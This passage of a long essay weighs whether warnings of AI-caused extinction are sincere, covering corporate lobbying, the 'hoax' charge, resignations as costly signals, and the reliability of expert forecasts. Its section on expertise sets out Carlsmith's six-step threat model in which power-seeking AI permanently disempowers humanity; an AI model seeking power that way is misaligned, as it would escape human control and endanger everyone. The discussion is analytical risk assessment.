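The draft would also have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

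This is strong evidence that Anthropic tries to shape the law in its own interest. But it wants weaker rules, while Ng accuses companies of exaggerating the danger to get strict ones. A company with that plan would be unlikely to draft a bill under which its critics expect evaluators to compete to offer the least bothersome audit. Hashim suggests a simpler explanation, that the executive branch had targeted Anthropic and the company now wanted to protect itself.

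On the whole, the lobbying record shows that companies call for regulation and then resist much of what legislators propose. This is a good reason to distrust their promises about safety, but it gives little support to the idea that they invented the danger to keep out competitors. That idea also doesn't explain why professors have warned of the danger. Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng in October 2023 by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

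### Attention taken from present harms

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made the third charge with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in a March 2023 reply to the pause letter. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and come from the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. DAIR circulated the reply again when the extinction statement came out.

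Meredith Whittaker, president of the non-profit behind the messaging app Signal, has long argued that the main danger of AI is the power of the companies that control it. In the *Observer* in June 2023, she said of the industry's worried leaders, "These are the people who could actually pause AI if they wanted to." In a post quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the historian Émile Torres predicted that the signatories would never sign a similar document about the harm AI companies were already causing.

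Calo gives the fullest account of the motive. He argues that bias, surveillance, lost jobs and energy use are expensive to fix, and shareholders dislike the expense, whereas a company can respond to a hypothetical threat with some white papers and workshops. He anticipates the reply that society can deal with both kinds of danger, and answers that money and attention are finite. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, told PopSci that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms, and also reckless to ignore them.

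This charge resembles the concreteness objection, which also puts existing harms first, but it adds the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe, and others headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and participants remained more concerned about present harms.

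Those experiments measured the opinions of ordinary people just after they had read a few headlines. Legislators and grant-makers have tighter limits on their time and money, so talk of extinction could still distract them. But California in 2024 was not an example. In the weeks around his veto of SB 1047, the one prominent bill about catastrophe, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills on issues such as faked images and election deception. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk but left those on child safety in force, the opposite of what a company would want if it were using extinction to escape rules on present harms.

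Torres's prediction was partly right. Altman and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction and have not signed anything as prominent about bias or surveillance. But Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had already signed the pause letter, which also warned of propaganda and job losses. The charge of distraction is more convincing against company heads than against all the signatories.

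### Who gains from playing the danger down

A company that sells AI has at least as good a reason to call it safe as to call it dangerous. In late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, Lovely reviewed the public statements of the most powerful people in technology. Musk was the only current leader of one of those nine firms who had explicitly said that AI might cause human extinction. Jeff Bezos, the chairman of Amazon, had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, and its value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years.

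Lovely argues that if fear of extinction served the interests of big technology companies, more of their leaders would encourage it. Some executives below the top level are exceptions, such as Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who signed the extinction statement. Bill Gates also signed, but he had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020.

Meta is the usual example of a company with a commercial interest in denying the risk. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner and asked him to stop talking so alarmingly about AI, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which Lovely cites. Zuckerberg brought several of his researchers, including LeCun, for support, and worried that lawmakers might come to think companies like Facebook would harm the world. Two years later he called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. From 2023 Meta let others download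 its Llama models for free, so it also stood to lose more than most companies from any law restricting open release.

None of this shows that LeCun's opinions came from his employer. He has technical reasons for them, which other researchers can examine, as they can Hinton's. Ng also has commercial interests, since he founded a fund that builds AI start-ups and has been a director of Amazon since 2024. Researchers who study present harms compete with extinction researchers for grants and journalists' attention. However, Gebru does not seem to have been looking after her own interests when she lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper critical of language models.

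Almost everyone who knows a lot about AI earns a living from it in some way, so a reader who dismisses every expert with a financial interest will have few left on either side. Dismissing only the worried experts on these grounds would prejudge the question.

### President Trump and the "hoax"

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, President Trump took up the charge of hype. He wrote that the idea of AI seizing control and wiping out humanity was "a HOAX". He blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, said it pleased only China, and compared the fears to warnings about climate change. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

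*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had already blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the coming elections and the growing threat that open-source AI posed to the leading companies.

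Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Philip Morris is a partial answer, since it asked for regulation it expected to survive comfortably. But Trump's question conflicts with Sacks's theory, because rules that protected the companies from open-source competitors would not bankrupt them. The executives' warnings are less credible if they stand to gain from such rules, and more credible if the rules they ask for would ruin their companies, since they would then be speaking against their own interests.

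The president had interests too. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting on falling prices, wrote that Trump opposed a slowdown because the AI boom was the only thing holding up the American economy (财联社, a Chinese financial news service, *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI*, 2026). Burry's way of investing may also give him an interest in persuading people that the boom is fragile.

By November, Trump sounded milder. He said in an interview that the dangers were manageable, that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not make the United States fall behind, and that he was willing to work with Democrats on them. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treated this as a sign of a new openness. The change was smaller than it seemed, because Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) had reported that he was not against some guardrails on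 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts. Calling the dangers manageable still contradicts calling them a hoax, and Trump gave no new evidence about AI for either description.

### What a motive does to a claim

Rejecting a claim because of its source is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Philip Morris had a commercial reason to support regulating cigarettes in 2009, but cigarettes do cause cancer. For decades before that, tobacco companies had a commercial reason to deny that cigarettes were dangerous, and their denials were false. The companies' motives were equally strong in both periods, so anyone who wanted to know whether smoking kills had to look at the medical evidence.

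The same applies to the arguments for extinction risk. If Amodei argues that AI systems may soon be able to build their successors without human help, his argument is as good or as bad as it would be if someone with nothing to gain had made it.

But questioning Amodei's motives is not a fallacy when someone has not studied the arguments and believes in the danger only because he does. That person is relying on his testimony, and the critics are right that a warning he would have given whether or not the danger was real is very weak evidence.

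Discounting a warning because of commercial interest does not turn it into evidence of safety. A listener who ignores AI executives entirely should return to their original estimate of the risk rather than drop it to zero. Critics who move from "they have an interest in saying so" to "it is a hoax" miss this distinction.

Some statements should also be discounted more than others. An anonymous employee of a leading AI company told Lovely that its founders' concern was usually genuine and had little to do with hype or capture, but this is one insider vouching for others and should not persuade anyone who isn't already persuaded. Altman's blog post of February 2015 is better evidence of what he believed because he had less to gain from it at the time, although he wrote it before he knew anything about the systems his company would build. The 2026 calls for a slowdown also deserve some weight,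 since a real slowdown would be costly to the companies that asked for it, but less than if those companies had slowed down on their own.

A sceptical reader of the 2023 extinction statement can exclude all signatories with a stake in an AI company. This removes Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and anyone else on a company's payroll, but leaves Bengio, Russell and most of the professors.

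## Resignations and other costly signals

Anyone can say that AI may kill everyone without believing it, but fewer people would leave a well-paid job or risk most of their savings over a danger they thought was imaginary. When a speaker gives something up to make a warning, self-interest is a less likely explanation, so the warning is better evidence that they believe it.

### Cheap talk and Spence's model

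Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and can't be held to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, a stranger who tells you that your train leaves from platform 4 has no reason to lie. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that listeners can learn less from cheap talk the more their interests differ from the speaker's.

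A costly signal is an act that would not be worth its cost to someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which employers cannot tell able applicants from less able ones. An able worker produces 2 units of value and a less able worker produces 1. Education makes nobody more productive in this model, but an amount *y* of it costs less able workers *y* and able workers only *y*/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

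- A less able worker gets the education only if 2 − *y\** > 1, which means that *y\** must be below 1.
- An able worker gets it if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means that *y\** must be below 2.

If employers require an education level of 1.5, only the able workers study, and a diploma reliably identifies them. If employers require 0.5, everyone studies, and if they require 3, nobody does, so in both cases employers learn nothing about who is able.

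When an AI researcher resigns in protest, the financial loss is the same whether or not the researcher believes in the danger. The difference is in what they get for it. A believer can stop working on something that might kill their family, and can warn people freely. A pretender gets only the attention. The resignation separates the two if

value of leaving to a pretender < cost of leaving < value of leaving to a believer

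Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving with a public warning is worth $800,000 to a believer and $100,000 to a pretender. If leaving means losing less than $100,000, both would resign, but if the loss is between $100,000 and $800,000, only the believer would.

| Shares lost by leaving | Believer's net gain | Pretender's net gain | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $750,000 | $50,000 | Both |
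| $500,000 | $300,000 | −$400,000 | Only the believer |
| $2 million | −$1.2 million | −$1.9 million | Neither |

People vary too much for resignations to perfectly separate employees who believe in the danger from those who do not. If 20% of believers would resign and 1% of non-believers would, a resignation has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favour of sincere belief. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a particular employee believed in the danger should be about 95% sure after the employee resigns. If the employee stays, the estimate should fall only to about 45%, because most believers stay too.

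### What it cost to sign the extinction statement

A tenured professor who signed the 2023 extinction statement risked embarrassment at most, not their job or salary. Dan Hendrycks thought fear of embarrassment had kept many researchers quiet, but the risk shrank as the list grew. The first people to agree did not know who would join them. Once Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were at the top of the list, a professor could sign alongside the field's most eminent researchers.

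Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the same sentence as their bosses, so they had little to fear. The two Meta employees on the later list risked more, because Yann LeCun, their company's chief AI scientist, publicly dismissed the danger.

The chief executives gave up almost nothing by signing the one-sentence extinction statement, because it required no action from their companies. Following the pause letter would have required them to give up far more, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it. Elon Musk signed the letter in the month he incorporated xAI, but he too gave up little, because xAI had no model in training to pause.

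Warnings have since become riskier for company heads. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Such criticism is unwelcome around a share sale, but the damage is hard to estimate, and the sale still set a record.

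### What Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He gave up a salary and an influential post. But he was already rich from Google's $44 million purchase of his start-up ten years earlier, and he might have retired soon anyway, since he said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. Telling reporters that part of him regretted his life's work was probably harder for him than losing the income. Scientists seldom volunteer that their main achievement may have been a mistake, and if Hinton had wanted only attention, he could have got plenty by celebrating his work.

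Bengio, who had no company job to leave, kept his professorship in Montreal and moved his research from making AI more capable to making it safe. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit for that purpose, with about $30 million from donors. The change took time away from a successful line of research, which is a real sacrifice for a scientist of about sixty. He lost no pay, since tenure lets professors change their subject, and the new work brought him donors and a prominent role advising governments.

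Daniel Kokotajlo's case fits Spence's model better. He worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI's exit papers required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, risking shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the papers that May, OpenAI dropped the condition, and he kept the shares.

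Kokotajlo lost nothing in the end, but his refusal is just as strong a signal, because he had good reason to expect the loss when he made the choice. It is strong evidence that he was sincere, but that was already fairly clear to people who knew his work, since he had written about AI catastrophe for years before he joined OpenAI. Hinton gave up less relative to his wealth, but his change of mind was more informative because it was a surprise.

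Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced it in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior ones sounded calmer in the press than in private. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he was leaving the industry, and that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under but did not call it fake.

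Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four, so he left two months before any of his equity vested. Had he waited, he would have received his first shares at around the time the company went public. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. A blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), relays a report that he joined only in July. If so, he was further from his first shares than he said, but he still left with none. Mills gives no value for the shares, so we can't tell how much money Coxon gave up.

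Coxon kept his equity in OpenAI, so his remark about having nothing to gain applies to only one of the two companies he criticised. If talk of extinction makes AI companies more valuable, he still stands to profit. But he also wrote that preventing disaster might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would badly hurt OpenAI's value. He was arguing against his remaining financial interest, and that is better evidence of his sincerity than the unvested shares are.

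### How insiders and officials replied to Coxon

Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. In September, unusually, people still working at the companies agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, replied within an hour and a half of Coxon's post. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

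Hubinger's reply supports Coxon's claim about what insiders believe, but Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, about three years away. Coxon also gave no probability, so his "could" might mean 1% or 50%.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that more senior employees were generally more concerned (reported in Constantin 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). One might expect the opposite if concern came from inexperience or from not knowing what the company's best systems can do. But seniority at Anthropic may mostly reflect who was worried enough to join early, since its founders left OpenAI partly over safety and its first recruits joined a small company known mainly for that concern.

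Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), so his worry was already known, but his view that the danger might be close was new.

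Other replies came from staff at OpenAI and former staff of Google DeepMind. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several, including one by Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so saying it costs him nothing. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would feel the same when Anthropic's share sale made them rich.

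These employees took some risk by contradicting their companies' careful public tone. The risk fell as more of them spoke, much as it had for those who signed the extinction statement. Paddo calls this a "preference cascade", a term borrowed from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in which people reveal a view they already held privately after others reveal it. Hubinger's early reply is therefore stronger evidence of his sincerity than the twentieth such post is of its author's.

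According to paddo, Amodei told CNN five days after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary, while Amodei had just published a plan that ruled out halting model training. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Amodei's interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper. When asked whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei replied that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic, and Coxon promptly denied this. In Soares's account, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". The interview only weakly supports Coxon's warning, but it fits his complaint that executives choose their words for the press.

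The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warning, telling a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about AI putting 40% of Americans out of work and destroying humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and work with the government could reduce the harms. Michael gave no technical reason to think the insiders were mistaken. He also had a stake in the matter, having led the military's adoption of AI and its failed negotiations with Anthropic.

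Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, objected to the timing. Anthropic was weeks away from going public, and sceptics noticed that *The Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Three AI policy accounts then shared the post within 15 minutes. Paddo concludes that Coxon had given the newspaper his story in advance, as people who leave with a message usually do. Someone who wanted attention would plan publicity, but so would someone who thought that everyone was in danger and needed to hear about it, so the planning doesn't help distinguish between the two motives.

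### Sincere people can be wrong

In 2011 the American radio preacher Harold Camping announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May. Some of his followers left their jobs, and a retired transport worker in New York spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements to warn the public. The spending left no reasonable doubt that the worker believed the prediction, but it was not evidence that the prediction was true.

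AI researchers know far more about AI than Camping's followers knew about the end of the world, but in both cases a sacrifice can prove at most that the person believes what they say. Suppose that 60% of researchers would come to believe in the danger if it were real and 40% would if it were not. Knowing for certain that one researcher believes in it would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. A listener who thought the danger was 30% likely to be real should move to 39%, however much the researcher gave up. Only better judgement among researchers could raise that ratio, and how good their judgement is is a separate question.

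The loss also has to be large for the person who bears it. Kokotajlo stood to lose most of what his family owned. A founder with several billion dollars could give up a hundred times as much without it changing their daily life. Well-paid engineers at the leading companies are in between, and those who have already sold some shares could give up money more easily than a new recruit could.

Leaving has rewards too. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Kokotajlo founded a forecasting organisation and wrote a widely read scenario about AI's near future. Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days, and he was on CNN the day after he published it. But these rewards bear on Coxon's sincerity only if he could have expected them, and earlier announcements had drawn far less attention. By paddo's figures, Leike's had reached about 6 million views and Sharma's about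 1 million. Someone who planned a resignation for the fame would have expected to give up a career in one of the best-paid industries in the world for a week of attention in a small field.

More seriously, the public hears only from employees who voice their concerns publicly. Thousands of people work at the leading AI companies. If one in a thousand would resign publicly over a mistaken fear, a workforce of 5,000 would produce five public resignations even if there were no danger. The number of resignations is therefore poor evidence about what the whole workforce thinks.

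Not everyone who stays is a sceptic. Some have families to support or visas that depend on their jobs. Others, like Hubinger, believe in the danger and think they can do more about it from inside. His reply is more useful evidence than another resignation would have been, because it shows that someone can put the chance of extinction above 10% and still stay at an AI company.

### Why people who fear the technology keep building it

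If resigning shows that a researcher believes in the danger, continuing to build AI seems to show that a company leader does not. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it is natural to ask whether people who sincerely expect catastrophe and carry on at full speed are a "death cult". Mowshowitz argues in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should obviously stop and tell everyone else to stop, unless they have a very good reason to continue.

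The usual reason for building AI despite the risk is that a rival would build it anyway. Altman made this argument to Musk in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Amodei made a version of it in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he explained how he thinks a careful company makes the others safer. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits who care about it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and he says that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice.

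This argument is at least coherent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chief executive thinks the chance of extinction is 20% if their company shuts down and 18% if it stays in the race. On these estimates, staying lowers the risk by two percentage points, which would do more good than almost anything else one person could do. The executive can therefore sincerely believe in an 18% chance of extinction and keep running the company. The chance might be 2% if every company stopped, but no single executive can bring that about.

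The weakness is that the 18% is the executive's own estimate of how much safer the world is with their company in it, and the executive will be very rich if the answer is "safer". Leaders of competing companies can each make the same estimate, but they cannot all be more careful than their competitors. A strong competitor also speeds up the race. Amodei admits this tension, writing that Anthropic influences others more when it leads but that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

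Even if the argument is right, it only justifies not quitting alone for ever, and a company has other options. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes one in which a leading company announces that it has stopped research on making its models more capable, moves those staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. The company would then lose only the time it spent paused, and would not leave the field to its rivals. Irving concedes that it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following. Soares is unsure whether building AI under these conditions can be moral, but thinks that anyone who takes on the responsibility must also do everything possible to change the conditions.

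On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said that it would, on its own, wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to improve later ones, and delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days is absurdly little given the danger Amodei describes. He calculates that if six more generations of models were enough to lose control, the waits would add up to 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do.

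These steps can be judged as signals too. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not see a sacrifice, and an executive who did not care about extinction would also take a step that raised the share price. The six-week delay is harder to dismiss as a signal. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company will eventually have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work. If the lead is that small now, a six-week delay could use up all of it, provided that competitors keep training and that Anthropic would have started in November without the new policy. Outsiders can't easily check either condition.

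CA23 infers from Anthropic's conduct that it means to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then stop and use its lead to do alignment research. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a similar plan. Buterin objects that, until the company stops, this plan looks the same as simply trying to win. In Spence's terms, sincere and insincere companies would both send this signal, so an observer can't use the race to tell which kind of company is running it. An observer could tell them apart only by what a company does once it has a lead and could profit from keeping it.

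A person who thought AI would probably kill everyone within ten years would have to be extraordinarily confident in their own company to keep building it. Amodei does not claim to think extinction is that likely. He writes that safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A leader who puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%, expects AI to cure most diseases and assumes that rivals will keep building it could act as these leaders have. Their conduct is therefore good evidence that they do not expect extinction, but it does little to show that they think it is impossible.

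## Whether AI researchers can judge this risk, and why they disagree

A researcher who risks most of their family's savings to warn about AI almost certainly believes the warning. Whether others should believe it depends on how well AI researchers can judge such a danger, and a Turing Award for deep learning is weak evidence of that ability.

### What the signatories are expert in

Researchers who build AI systems learn a lot about how the systems behave and something about how fast they improve, but very little about how companies, governments and armies would respond if a system got out of control.

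In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first circulated in 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the case for extinction-level danger into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six probabilities. The last column below is not part of his argument.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Who probably knows most about it |
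|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and pursues goals becomes feasible to build | 65% | AI researchers |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Economists |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | AI researchers |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | AI researchers and security specialists |
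| This continues until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Historians, political scientists and military planners |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Philosophers |

The product is about 5%, the same as ESPAI's median, though nothing suggests that many of the survey's respondents reached their estimates this way. Carlsmith has since raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The fifth step, about humanity's response, affects the overall probability as much as any technical step. If the fifth step's probability were 10%, the overall probability would be 1.3%, and if it were 80%, about 10%. A researcher who judged every technical step correctly could still arrive at either figure. Some signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, such as the former nuclear regulator Allison Macfarlane, have seen firsthand how governments handle dangerous technology, but they have to rely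 on others' judgment of the technical steps.

Hinton has already made one well-known mistake of this kind, when he was roughly right about a technology but wrong about its effect on a profession. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to patients and doctors, carry legal responsibility and deal with unusual cases.

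### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgement, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people like fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without being able to explain them. They expected to disagree about intuition, but in a 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed that it deserves trust only under two conditions. The same cues must tend to come before the same results, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident does not show that the conditions hold.

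An engineer who trains neural networks can change a setting and see within hours or days whether the model learns better. She gets this feedback hundreds of times a year, so her colleagues should probably listen if she has a hunch that a training run is about to fail. When she predicts what AI will be able to do in ten years, she has to wait ten years for feedback, and by then the methods have changed. There is no feedback on predictions of extinction, so a researcher's gut feeling about it deserves little more trust than anyone else's.

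The best-known evidence on long-range forecasts by experts comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. For about two decades he collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. On average, they were barely more accurate on their own subjects than well-read people from other fields, and less accurate than simple rules such as assuming a trend would continue. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. The more accurate forecasters tended to draw on many ideas and change their minds often, while those who explained everything with one big theory did worst.

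Grace and colleagues cite Tetlock's work when discussing a limitation of their survey, which is that its respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting. Tetlock's findings may not fully apply to people predicting progress in their own laboratories, since his subjects were not engineers. But predicting whether humanity will survive a new technology is much closer to political forecasting than to engineering.

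### How the researchers' forecasts turned out

Each round of ESPAI asked when AI would be able to do specific tasks, and enough time has passed to check some of the answers. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander scored the 2016 and 2022 rounds in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Other judges helped him decide when AI had first done each task.

The 2016 respondents did well at predicting when AI would reach 32 milestones. Some milestones came early and others late, with no consistent bias. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range, which was that AI had not yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, though they had been 90% sure it would have by then. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives their median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if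 the milestone was reached and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the respondents did only a little better than if they had always said 50%. But their score would have been worse if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times slower (0.26) or 1.5 times faster (0.29), so their general sense of the pace was about right.

The 2022 respondents forecast badly, although they came from the same two conferences and saw the same questions. By Alexander's count, AI had reached nine of the milestones, all earlier than the respondents expected, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. AI had already reached some of these milestones when the survey went out.

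| Milestone | Date expected in 2016 | Date expected in 2022 | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a description | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
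| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for something fairly hard, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later, half the six-year shift expected if respondents always gave the same number of years. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky. Respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would manage first, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

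The Putnam result came after Alexander's article. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best student had scored 90.

The largest known forecasting errors have since been in mathematics. The 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top journals, and 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, about 24 years earlier than the respondents expected.

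As worded, that milestone requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", but Alpöge guided Claude's approach for part of the work. A result from the previous month comes closer to meeting it. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had found, with no human input, the core algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The theorem-proving milestone is harder to score because it requires AI to routinely choose its own theorems and prove them, but it no longer looks two decades away.

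Other forecasts from 2023 have held up better or are too recent to judge. Respondents thought AI would need 19 years to do a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. In March 2025 a paper by an AI system from the Japanese company Sakana AI passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, one of the conferences whose authors ESPAI surveys, but workshops have lower standards than the main programme. Respondents in 2016 were too optimistic about physical work. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by 2021 or 2022, but Alexander found in 2023 that none could.

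### Two dates for the same event

ESPAI's answers already show that many respondents had no settled view. In 2023, one group gave a 50% chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group, asked about every *occupation*, gave 2116 as the date for the same chance. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues suggest some possible explanations, such as that the word "occupation" may have made respondents think more about physical work, but a 69-year gap is hard to explain this way.

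The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave a date 17 years away on average, while the answers of those asked for probabilities at fixed dates implied 34 years.

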